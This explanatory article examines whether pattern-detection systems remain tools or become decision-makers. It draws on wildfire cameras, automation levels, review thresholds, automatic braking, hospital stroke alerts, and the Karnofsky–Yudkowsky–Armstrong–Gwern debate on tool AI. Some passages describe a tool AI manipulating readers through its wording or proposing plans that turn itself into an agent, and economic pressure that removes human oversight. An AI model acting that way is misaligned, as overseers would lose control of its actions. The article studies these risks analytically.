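# Tool AI and agentic AI: whether pattern-detection systems can be kept from taking decisions

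## Detection, recommendation, decision and action: the basic terms

Tool AI is a system that produces information for a person to consider and takes no action itself. Agentic AI, or an agent, chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, with limited human involvement in each step. The term "tool AI" comes from a dispute about advanced AI that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began in 2012, but the distinction also applies to ordinary software in hospitals, courts and insurance companies. Much of that software does pattern detection, which means finding and marking a feature, an anomaly or a likely outcome in data. A person then decides what to do about it.

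One afternoon in March 2026, software monitoring the smoke cameras of Arizona Public Service, Arizona's largest electric utility, flagged possible smoke on a feed from Coconino National Forest. Analysts confirmed that it wasn't cloud or dust and alerted the utility and the state's forest service. Firefighters contained the Diamond Fire before it grew past 7 acres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026).

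People checked that alert, sent the crews and fought the fire. This arrangement looks less secure where staff have time for only a fraction of the cases, or where the software is right so often that disagreeing with it feels rash. The questions are whether pattern-detection systems can speed up human decisions without in effect making them, what pushes these systems toward deciding, and which designs, procedures and laws keep the decision with people.

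### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate some functions much more than others.

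In a camera network, data gathering is fully automatic. ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,200 cameras developed by the University of California, San Diego, records 10 million images a day, according to KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026). Each camera therefore records roughly 8,000 images a day, or one every eleven seconds, and the total is far more than any staff could watch. Software and people share the analysis. The software marks smoke, and analysts discard false alerts, such as one at the camera company Pano AI that was caused by a snow blower on a Colorado mountain. Sonia Kastner, the company's chief executive, says that a person reviews every alert before it goes out. The software's part is data pre-analysis, which means sorting, summarising or scoring data before a person looks at it. Falconer (2026), in *How AI is playing a growing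 role in wildfire response*, quotes a US wildfire official who values AI for helping to "separate noise from reality".

People still decide how to respond. Patrick Roberts, a researcher at RAND, told the Los Angeles Times what remains to be decided after a correct detection: whether to send help at once or keep watching, where to send it, and whether to consider evacuation. Crews and aircraft then carry out the decision.

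A recommendation is an intermediate level on the scale of automation for selecting a decision. Software can list several options, name one, or start an action unless somebody objects within a minute. The last of these is close to full automation.

The prize foundation XPRIZE (2026) ran a competition track in which machines had to perform all four functions. Entrants had to detect and suppress a high-risk fire within ten minutes, over an area about the size of San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose combined, while ignoring decoy fires, according to PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026). Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* reports that the defence company Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires in Alaska, and that no team won the grand prize. The judges still placed Anduril first in the track. They gave second place to Dryad Networks for a demonstration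 of "end-to-end autonomy" with 170 sensors and a set of drones, according to T&D World's *XPRIZE and PG&E Award $3.5 Million to Teams to Advance Wildfire*. Teams can therefore build systems that perform all four functions without a person, but the finals provide little evidence that these systems are reliable yet.

The four functions describe what the software does better than they describe how people behave around it. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves stressed that automation changes the work left to people and can add new demands for coordination. They wanted designers to judge automation first by its effects on human performance. In a later exchange among human-factors researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning went further and agreed with a critic that such models may not describe what operators actually do in complex systems.

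### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is the sequence from an event, through detection, analysis, decision and action, to seeing the result. For the Diamond Fire, it ran from the first smoke to the fire's containment. Pattern detection mostly shortens the early part of the loop. Cindy Kobold, a meteorologist at Arizona Public Service, says detection comes about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average.

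The gain in California is harder to determine. Phillip SeLegue, chief of intelligence at the state fire agency Cal Fire, told KBIA that the cameras detected 915 fires in 2025 before the public reported them. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, which relays an announcement by the camera maker, he refers to 3,600 fires and says the alert came before any 911 report more than half the time. That would be more than 1,800 fires. The two counts must measure different things, and all these figures come from organisations that use or sell the cameras.

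Faster detection also makes the human decision a larger share of the total delay. Suppose a fire goes unnoticed for 50 minutes, the dispatcher takes 10 minutes to decide and the crew takes 30 minutes to arrive. The decision accounts for one ninth of the delay. If detection becomes 45 minutes faster, the same 10 minutes account for two ninths. The dispatcher is no slower than before, but anyone trying to reduce the delay further will look at the dispatcher's decision. A ten-minute limit for the whole loop, such as the one in the wildfire competition, leaves hardly any time for a person to deliberate.

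The loop also affects whether people learn of a system's errors. Someone will eventually see and report a fire that the cameras miss, but if software passes a fraudulent invoice as ordinary, the fraud may never come to light, in which case nobody corrects the software.

### Formal and effective authority

Someone has formal authority when law or an organisation's rules give them the power to decide. Effective authority is the degree to which an output settles the outcome in practice, whoever formally makes the decision. A fire dispatcher has formal authority over the crews, but the outputs of the analyst and the software also have some effective authority, because the dispatcher never hears of an alert that the analyst has discarded, and the analyst never sees an image that the software left unmarked.

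A system can hold a great deal of effective authority without being an agent or learning from data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five technical types: hand-coded rules, learned models that experts can inspect, learned models that they cannot, general-purpose models such as chatbots, and agents. It sharply separates systems that produce outputs from systems that act, because officials have to supervise an agent while it runs and cannot simply check its results one by one afterwards. Its examples of hand-coded rules, the simplest type, are the programs that determine eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California. Caseworkers there often review a sample of the outputs before these become final, and the program effectively decides the cases outside the sample.

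### What a threshold decides

A threshold is the score above which a system flags a case. For example, a system might screen 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are of the kind it looks for. At a given threshold, it might have a sensitivity of 90% (the share of those cases that it flags) and a specificity of 95% (the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
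|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are right, so a careful reviewer will reject most of them and feel in charge. But nobody looks at the other 9,415 cases, including the 10 the system missed, so setting the threshold decided their outcome. A person set it, perhaps an engineer at the vendor or a manager at the hospital, and so made one decision for all the cases without looking at any of them.

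Moving the threshold reduces either missed cases or false alarms and increases the other. Suppose lowering it raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 90%. The system now finds 95 of the 100 true cases and produces 1,085 flags. Staff have 500 more files to read, five of which are true cases.

Staff may not have time to review even the original 585 flagged cases. If they can review only 200, somebody has to put the flags in order, usually by score. Using scores to set which cases people see, in what order and how closely is called triage. The ranking then decides the other 385, which nobody reviews. If the ranking is perfect, all 90 true cases among the flags fall within the first 200. If it is no better than chance, the first 200 contain about 31 of them and the other 59 go unread. With the 10 true cases that scored below the threshold, about 69 of the 100 true cases are never considered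 by a person, even though the rule may still give a named official the decision on every one.

### Agreement, switching and withheld outputs

Counting how often people's decisions match the output is a misleading way to measure effective authority. Somebody who wrote "no" on all 10,000 files above without opening one would match the system in 9,415 of them, or 94%. Agreement can also be high because both the person and the system are accurate. If an expert and a system are each right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in just over 90% of cases even though neither has influenced the other.

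The switch rate measures how often people who first disagree with a system change to its answer. It counts only initial disagreements because those are the cases where the system's influence can show. For example, two offices might handle 1,000 cases each, with staff recording a judgement before they see the system's output. In each office, that judgement differs from the system's in 100 cases. Staff then change to the system's answer in 80 of those cases in one office and 10 in the other. The switch rates are 80% and 10%, but final agreement with the system differs much less, at 98% and 91%.

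A high switch rate does not prove bad work, since the system may have been right in most of those disagreements. Judging the rate requires knowing the true outcomes. The concern is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, which researchers have studied in experiments on working procedures. The bias can also lead people to ignore problems the machine has not flagged, as when an observer ignores visible smoke because no alert has come. An override, a person's decision to depart from the system's recommendation, must also be judged against the true outcome.

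The switch rate requires staff to make a first judgement before they see the score, but in many workplaces the score is on the screen when the file opens. An organisation can avoid this problem by hiding the output in a randomly chosen share of cases and comparing the decisions. Suppose staff act on 70% of flagged cases when they see the flag and on 40% when it is hidden. Because the cases were chosen at random, the gap of 30 percentage points measures the effect of showing the flag.

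The same method can cover cases below the threshold if reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged cases, but this takes much more reading. A sample of 500 from the 9,415 unflagged cases would contain, on average, about 0.5 missed cases. To find five of the ten missed cases, staff would have to read about half of the unflagged cases.

### Three positions a system can hold

Measurements like these are of little use unless we know what a workplace expects of the person using the system. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) who had used such systems for at least three months. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, took place at the participant's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The sample is small, and each position the researchers describe comes almost entirely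 from one field, so the study cannot separate the effect of the position from the habits of medicine, banking or management. It does show that people can take very different positions toward software that officially only informs them.

In healthcare, the systems supported decisions by flagging anomalies or suggesting diagnoses, and doctors treated checking and overriding them as part of the job. "We make the final call," one radiologist said. The radiologist was stating who has formal authority and giving an honest impression of practice, but we cannot learn from an interview how often radiologists change their reading after seeing the system's flag.

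In finance, automated underwriting software approved or refused loans, and bankers had to explain the decisions to customers. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Bankers often could not tell which factors had led to a refusal, and they had few ways to record context, for instance that a bankruptcy had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. Workers had to answer for outcomes that the software decided, which Lee and colleagues call an asymmetry between accountability and authority.

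In management, the systems directed work. Some assigned shifts and stations in chain outlets. Others only made recommendations, and these cases are more instructive because people kept the formal authority. A recruiting director explained that the team usually goes with the recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The researchers counted a recommending system as a manager when the organisation expected people to follow it and asked for reasons only from those who did not. By that test, the same software could support a decision in one office and direct work in another, depending on who has to justify their choices.

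The authority also varied over time. A crew member at a chain said supervisors came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling system. The crew complied for a while after each visit, then went back to dividing up the work as they preferred.

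## The argument over tool AI, from Karnofsky to Gwern

The workers Lee and colleagues interviewed used software that an employer had already given a role. Karnofsky was concerned with an earlier decision by developers about whether a program should act on its conclusions at all. He raised it while considering whether GiveWell should recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is software that can match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

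The Singularity Institute expected AGI to act in the world in pursuit of a goal, and it wanted to work out in advance which goal would be safe. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, doubted that anyone could do this. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way. He thought a system that only reported its conclusions would allow such testing.

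### Calculating and executing

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore the answer.

Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one instruction. Both calculate which action A would maximise some measure P, given a dataset D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation by telling the user what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also scored well. Programmers can write the reporting version wherever they can separate the calculation from the step after it, which he believed was possible with nearly all modern software.

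Karnofsky had sketched the design a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, although it consists mostly of emails. In the sketch, the program turns the user's request into a measure of success. It then uses a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of each action on a fixed list, and reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

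Tallinn objected that somebody could attach a "master" program to such a tool, a simple loop that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and carries it out. Karnofsky accepted that this would probably be easy to write but doubted that sensible people would want it. He remarked that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn also asked what would happen if several groups owned such systems, since each would want to reduce the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner would probably win before any rivalry developed.

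Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, to a future in which the first AGI was a tool, had no side effects and was never used to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, though it captured his main intuitions. He concluded that they disagreed less about computer science than about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use such a system. Even if a program only prints a plan without executing it, its owners may not be satisfied with that.

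Critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. In his 2012 essay, he answered that the tool could recommend what to collect and leave the collecting to people, but he conceded that they could later skip some reviews once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. This is a sensible way to run any system, but it can also turn a tool into an agent without anyone having decided to build one, because people stop reviewing each step once it has a good record.

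### Yudkowsky on the reporting step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had argued in an earlier essay that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reposts this part of the critique for discussion. In it, Karnofsky replies that the argument is vague and does not address the example of ordinary software, which suggests that powerful optimisation can run in tool mode.

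Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, used the example of a route planner. There are too many possible routes for the planner to score them all, so it searches selectively. On hard problems, the answer therefore depends on the search method as well as the measure the program is supposed to maximise. A user who approves of the measure may still get a plan with features nobody asked for.

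A tool AI's reports may also be hard for people to check. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and scientists might have to trust its prediction of how the protein would fold because they had no way to confirm it themselves.

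Designers could try to solve this by requiring plans that people understand. But then the program has to choose its statements partly by their effect on a reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

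Another commenter, under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, found a related ambiguity in the prediction step. The program might predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if it displays that action. The two can differ even in ordinary navigation software, since a side street may be the fastest route for one driver but become very slow after the program recommends it to ten thousand.

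How much these objections matter depends on what a system can output. Software that draws a box around possible smoke can do little to influence an analyst through wording, while a program that writes an explanation can do much more. The problem of taking answers on faith also arises with systems that are nothing like superhuman planners. The bankers in the interviews could not tell why the underwriting software had refused a loan.

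In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a procedure for AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and implement it by other means. After enough good results they could automate more. Yudkowsky answered that the procedure failed at its first step because AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, so designers could specify a particular signal but not a state of the outside world. This problem is serious for AIXI but does not arise in the same form for a program that estimates travel times. Karnofsky's procedure closely resembles the way a cautious organisation introduces ordinary software, including the last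 step of automating more.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally runs as a tool. Computers reallocate memory, and cars adjust their fuel mixture and apply stability control, without waiting for human approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overlooked such software because they mostly notice the small part of a program they interact with. In his view, developers seek human advice only where the benefit justifies the effort, which it usually doesn't. He admitted, though, that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain by approving a machine's suggestion. Measurements such as the switch rate give a partial answer.

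### The tool as a resource in its own plan

Stuart Armstrong (2014), then a researcher at Oxford University, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could propose would be to turn the tool itself into an agent that pursues that goal. He supposed that somebody asks the tool how best to reach a goal with its owner's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, and the smarter it is, the better the plan of turning it into an agent becomes.

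The plan would not have to state this openly, since it could be a complicated scheme that turned the tool into an agent as a side effect. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong counted as an indirect way of making it an agent. The basic argument requires only that the program search through possible plans that include this one. Despite the essay's title, the program does not have to want anything.

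A commenter replied that a tool with a limited task would do the task and stop, just as Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu to somebody who asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that telling a program to suggest a plan and stop limits how long it runs, but not what the plan contains. He accepted that his was a toy example and that the real question was how far it applied beyond toy cases.

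That depends on the list of actions the program can consider. In Karnofsky's sketch the list is fixed, and if it contains only routes, or only "mark" and "do not mark", no entry would turn the program into an agent. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to systems asked for open-ended plans, and hardly at all to a program that looks for smoke. But the people who run such a program can search for other options themselves. A manager who wants a faster response to alerts will sooner or later notice that the software could send the crew.

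### Amdahl's law and the cost of a human step

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, based a general argument on that kind of incentive. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay revised over several years, Gwern argued that agents would be worth more money than tools and would also be more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time, removing it multiplies output by 1/(1 − *p*). Speeding up a step that takes half the time can therefore at most double output. For a step that takes 10% of the time, Gwern gives a maximum gain of 10%, but that is the time saved, and output rises by about 11%.

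As with the fire dispatcher, when the other steps get faster and the person still takes ten minutes, those ten minutes become a larger share of the delay. The table shows how much time an organisation would then save by removing the person.

| | Detection and analysis | Human decision | Action | Total | Total without the person | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | 70 min | 10 min | 20 min | 100 min | 90 min | 10% |
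| Faster detection | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | 35 min | 25 min | 29% |
| Faster detection and action | 5 min | 10 min | 5 min | 20 min | 10 min | 50% |

Better tools therefore increase the pressure to remove the person, even if nobody set out to build an agent and the person does the job as well as before.

However, the law concerns each step's share of the total time, and a ten-minute check takes ten minutes no matter how fast the other steps become. An organisation that has just cut a delay from 100 minutes to 35 might reasonably use ten of those 35 minutes for a check. The proportion matters most where rivals compete to be first, as in high-frequency trading. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay, so the firm could double its speed by removing the overseer. The same speed makes it hard for people to step in when something goes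 wrong. Gwern suggests that losses at the trading firm Knight Capital could mount before anyone had worked out the problem.

Staff capacity also matters, because a process can handle many cases at once. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per case gets through six an hour. If faster software flags sixty an hour, the organisation can use ten reviewers, rank the cases and leave most of them unread, or keep one reviewer and allow a minute per case. In the 35-minute process, cutting the decision from ten minutes to one saves 26% of the time, almost as much as removing the person. An organisation under this kind of pressure may therefore never need to take away the official's formal authority.

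Accuracy has a similar effect. Suppose the reviewer stops one harmful action in every 100 cases. Those 100 reviews take 1,000 minutes, so they are worthwhile if the harm is worse than 1,000 minutes of delay. If better software cuts the harmful actions to one in 1,000, the same reviewer spends 10,000 minutes for each one stopped. Unless the remaining errors are much more serious, review looks more wasteful as the tool becomes more accurate.

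Gwern describes such a change in advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the human players, often not grandmasters, left most of the play to the programs but still helped a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

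Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because every game has a clear result and players could see when their interventions had begun to lose them games. An office that never learns whether its refusals were right cannot tell whether its reviewers help. Gwern's aviation example is weaker. Most airline accidents now involve human error, but accident counts leave out flights on which a pilot corrected the automation. Gwern claims only that the pilot's net contribution to safety is unclear.

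Gwern argues that economic pressure favors agents, but accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on the essay's reading list, argues the opposing view that narrow tools will win economically.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is that systems able to choose actions become better at inference, the classifying and predicting that tools are built for. This argument would hold even if human review were free and instant. Gwern uses "action" broadly. A neural network acts in this sense when it concentrates its computation on one part of an image, spends longer on a difficult case, selects the examples it trains on, requests a new example or runs an experiment.

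Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within about one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. With randomly chosen temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it starts at 500 degrees and halves the remaining range each time, it needs ten. In simple problems like this, choosing each test based on earlier results reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), a result Gwern takes from a review by Settles (2010).

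Some data may not exist until a system acts. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that the records did not contain. Records of expert work have a similar gap. Where experts avoid disastrous mistakes, the records don't include what happens after one. Gwern points out that a tool trained on such records can therefore be dangerous outside routine use, even though it takes no actions.

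Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always equal or beat a tool. An agent can choose only to report, so it can do everything a tool can, and more. Its best possible performance on a task is therefore at least as good as the tool's.

This is correct for the best behaviour in each set, but training may not find the best behaviour, and a larger set takes more searching. Gwern says the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build, may need much more computation and sometimes learn less from the same data. With a limited budget, the tool may therefore be better. The proof also takes *V* as given. If *V* leaves out something people care about, the larger set gives the agent more ways to score well while doing harm, which was Karnofsky's reason for preferring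 a tool.

The proof also allows for an agent to do no better than a tool, which is nearly the case for a fixed classifier. If a program scores scans and no longer learns, its scores don't affect which scans it receives next. It therefore cannot get better data by acting, and freedom to act would not make it more accurate. An agent that could order a second scan of the same patient might do better. But a tool can recommend the second scan and let a doctor order it, though this causes a delay, much as Karnofsky suggested for data collection.

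Many of the other items on Gwern's list concern how a classifier is built. Developers can let an algorithm choose training examples and search for a better network design, then freeze the result before release. When a classifier concentrates on one corner of an image, that choice changes nothing outside the computer. These techniques show that good tools involve many internal choices, but not that a tool needs power over patients, loans or fire crews.

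The argument is stronger when a system's outputs affect the data it is later trained on. Suppose inspectors visit only the businesses that a program flags, and developers retrain the program on what the inspectors find. If the program misses a whole type of violation, retraining may never correct the error, because no one inspects the businesses it fails to flag. Inspecting a random sample of unflagged businesses would help. That is an experiment, and a system allowed to choose the sample might learn faster than one with a sample fixed in advance.

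Google Maps itself may be such a system. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic, and data about that traffic return to the program. Gwern assumes that Google also tests variations on its users to increase use of the service. For these reasons he calls the program a "secret agent". His essay's YouTube example is better documented. The company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error to increase a reward. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The system only suggests videos for users to choose from, but its training rewards it for what they do after seeing the suggestions.

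Karnofsky separates calculating from executing, but developers can still train a program on how it affects people, even if only people carry out its results. Leaving actions out of the training does not guarantee that a program will not behave like an agent either. Gwern notes that the language model GPT-3 learned only to predict text and could still imitate agents well.

### Collision warning and automatic braking

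Cars are a simpler setting for examining the economic argument, because similar sensors can either inform the driver or operate the brakes. Forward collision warning is a tool that gives an audible and visible alarm when a crash is imminent, and the driver decides what to do. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver has not. It performs all four functions, from gathering information to carrying out a decision, but it can take only one kind of action.

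The driver's reaction takes up a large part of this loop. Suppose a car travelling at 62 miles per hour, or about 28 metres per second, detects a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 48 metres to stop, so it stops with 12 metres to spare if the brakes engage at once. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to an alarm, the car covers about 42 metres before it begins to slow, and it hits the vehicle at nearly 50 miles per hour. A better detector would help the driver only by sounding the alarm earlier, when a crash is less certain.

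This affects where engineers should set each system's threshold. Suppose that timely braking prevents 100 units of harm and an unnecessary stop causes 5. Braking is then worthwhile when the probability of a crash exceeds 5/105, or about 5%. Suppose also that drivers respond in time to half of all warnings, so that a warning prevents 50 units of harm on average, and that a needless warning causes 0.1 units. A warning is then worthwhile when the probability exceeds about 0.2%. A car can therefore warn the driver early, on weak evidence, and wait to brake until the evidence is strong and the driver no longer has time to decide.

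The evidence on lives saved is less direct. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, estimated that its braking standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (2026), a French version of a Reuters report. The agency put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at between $5.82 billion and $7.26 billion. But the standard requires warning, automatic braking and pedestrian braking together, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The estimate is a forecast for the whole package, so it cannot show how much automatic braking adds to the warning. Measuring that would require comparing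 crash rates between similar cars, some with only a warning and some with both.

In 2016, without waiting for the standard, 20 carmakers voluntarily committed to fit automatic braking to nearly all their US vehicles by 2022. By the end of 2023, each had fitted it to at least 95% of them, according to Boursorama. This fits Gwern's prediction that systems which act will spread, although an industry-wide commitment is not the same as competition for customers.

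The system has a narrow task but must meet demanding requirements. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 when it detects a pedestrian. The car must also tell the driver when a malfunction or a change of settings leaves the system unable to meet the requirements, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* (2026).

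The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota and other manufacturers, asked a federal appeals court in January 2025 to review the standard. The group said compliance was practically impossible with available technology and warned that cars would brake unpredictably. The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light in the agency's preliminary tests, and that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change.

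Unneeded braking is the main danger of letting the system act. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026) describes an investigation, open since 2023, into 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle in the road. Some stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also reported false braking caused by overpass shadows or guardrails on curves. If the system had only given a warning, the driver could have kept going after a false alarm.

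Even so, the case for automatic braking is good, because without it the driver usually makes no decision at all in the last second or two. The system does one thing for a few seconds, and engineers can test it on a track at a stated speed before anyone buys the car. A driver who sees the danger earlier can brake first. If the car stops for a shadow, the driver knows at once that it made a mistake and can complain to the regulator, as the truckers did. People still decide when a car should brake for itself, but they do so in advance, through the standard and the threshold engineers set.

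By contrast, a reviewer with ten minutes in a 35-minute process has time to telephone someone, read a file or notice a fact that the software never received. Removing that reviewer would shorten the process by 29%, but it would also lose knowledge that a faster detector cannot replace. A customer whom the software wrongly refuses may be unable to recognise the mistake.

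## Stroke and sepsis alerts in hospitals

A patient having a severe stroke loses brain tissue with every delay, but doctors have minutes to act, which is enough time for a person to decide. Many hospitals therefore use software that looks for strokes on brain scans and alerts a specialist, who still chooses the treatment. Other software searches patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Both are tool AI. Most hospitals that measured the effect of stroke alerts found that treatment became faster. Sepsis alerts are usually false, and staff ignore many of them.

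### From the scan to the specialist's phone

The stroke software looks for a large-vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the main arteries supplying the brain. These blockages account for roughly 30–40% of ischaemic strokes (strokes caused by a blocked vessel) but 60% of death and dependency at 90 days, according to *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*. The treatment is thrombectomy, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the artery, usually from the groin, and removes the clot.

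Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that looks for blocked arteries in patients at four hospitals in the Houston area. A patient with a suspected stroke there has a CT scan, followed immediately by a second scan with dye that shows the arteries. The scanner sends the images to the software for analysis, which takes less than five minutes on average, including the transfer. The software then sends an alert to the stroke team's phones. A specialist can open the images on the phone, check the finding and discuss the patient with radiologists, nurses and the thrombectomy team in a shared message thread.

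The software can shorten the time between a scan and somebody looking at it, but not the wait for the scan itself. In many cases the alert arrived before the images were available on the hospital's usual viewing system. The message thread also saves time, because several departments can prepare at once.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software and switches it on on a different date. For much of the trial, some hospitals have the software and others don't, so researchers can separate its effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. The order was random, except that the academic hospital switched last because it had many trainees to prepare. The trial ran from January 2021 to February 2022 and included 243 thrombectomy patients, 140 before the switch and 103 after.

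The median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), and nearly all of it came after the scan had begun. The time until patients received a clot-dissolving drug hardly changed, which makes sense because doctors can give that drug without knowing which artery is blocked.

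These results do not show how many of the 11 minutes came from detection. The hospitals switched on the alert, the phone images and the messaging together, and the researchers suspect that staff may also have worked faster because colleagues could see what they were doing. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* comes closer to isolating the software's effect. It compares how 21 clinicians from England's National Health Service (NHS) read 20 cases with and without the software. They detected blockages more accurately and quickly with it. But half of the cases had a blockage, a much higher share than a hospital would see, and nobody had to assemble a team afterwards. In a prospective study by Savage and colleagues, however, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, software that flagged brain haemorrhages did not shorten the time radiologists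 took to report.

The Houston trial gives little evidence on whether patients recovered better. At 90 days, 42% of patients treated after the switch could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated before it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or serious harm. Mortality fell from 31% to 13%, more than an 11-minute saving would plausibly explain, and the researchers had no clear explanation. The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it cannot show how often the software raised false alerts or changed who received treatment.

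### Later evaluations in Europe

The largest evaluation, Nagaratnam's *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (2025), covers 452,952 patients treated between 2019 and 2023 at all 107 NHS hospitals in England that admit patients with acute stroke. During that time, 26 of the hospitals introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke, a program that analyses brain scans. Their thrombectomy rate rose from 2.3% to 4.6%, according to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025).

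The rate also rose at the hospitals without the software, from 1.6% to 2.6%, The Independent reported. If the rate at the 26 hospitals had risen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 3.7%. The remaining increase, about 0.9 of the 2.3 percentage points, could be due to the software or to anything else that set those hospitals apart.

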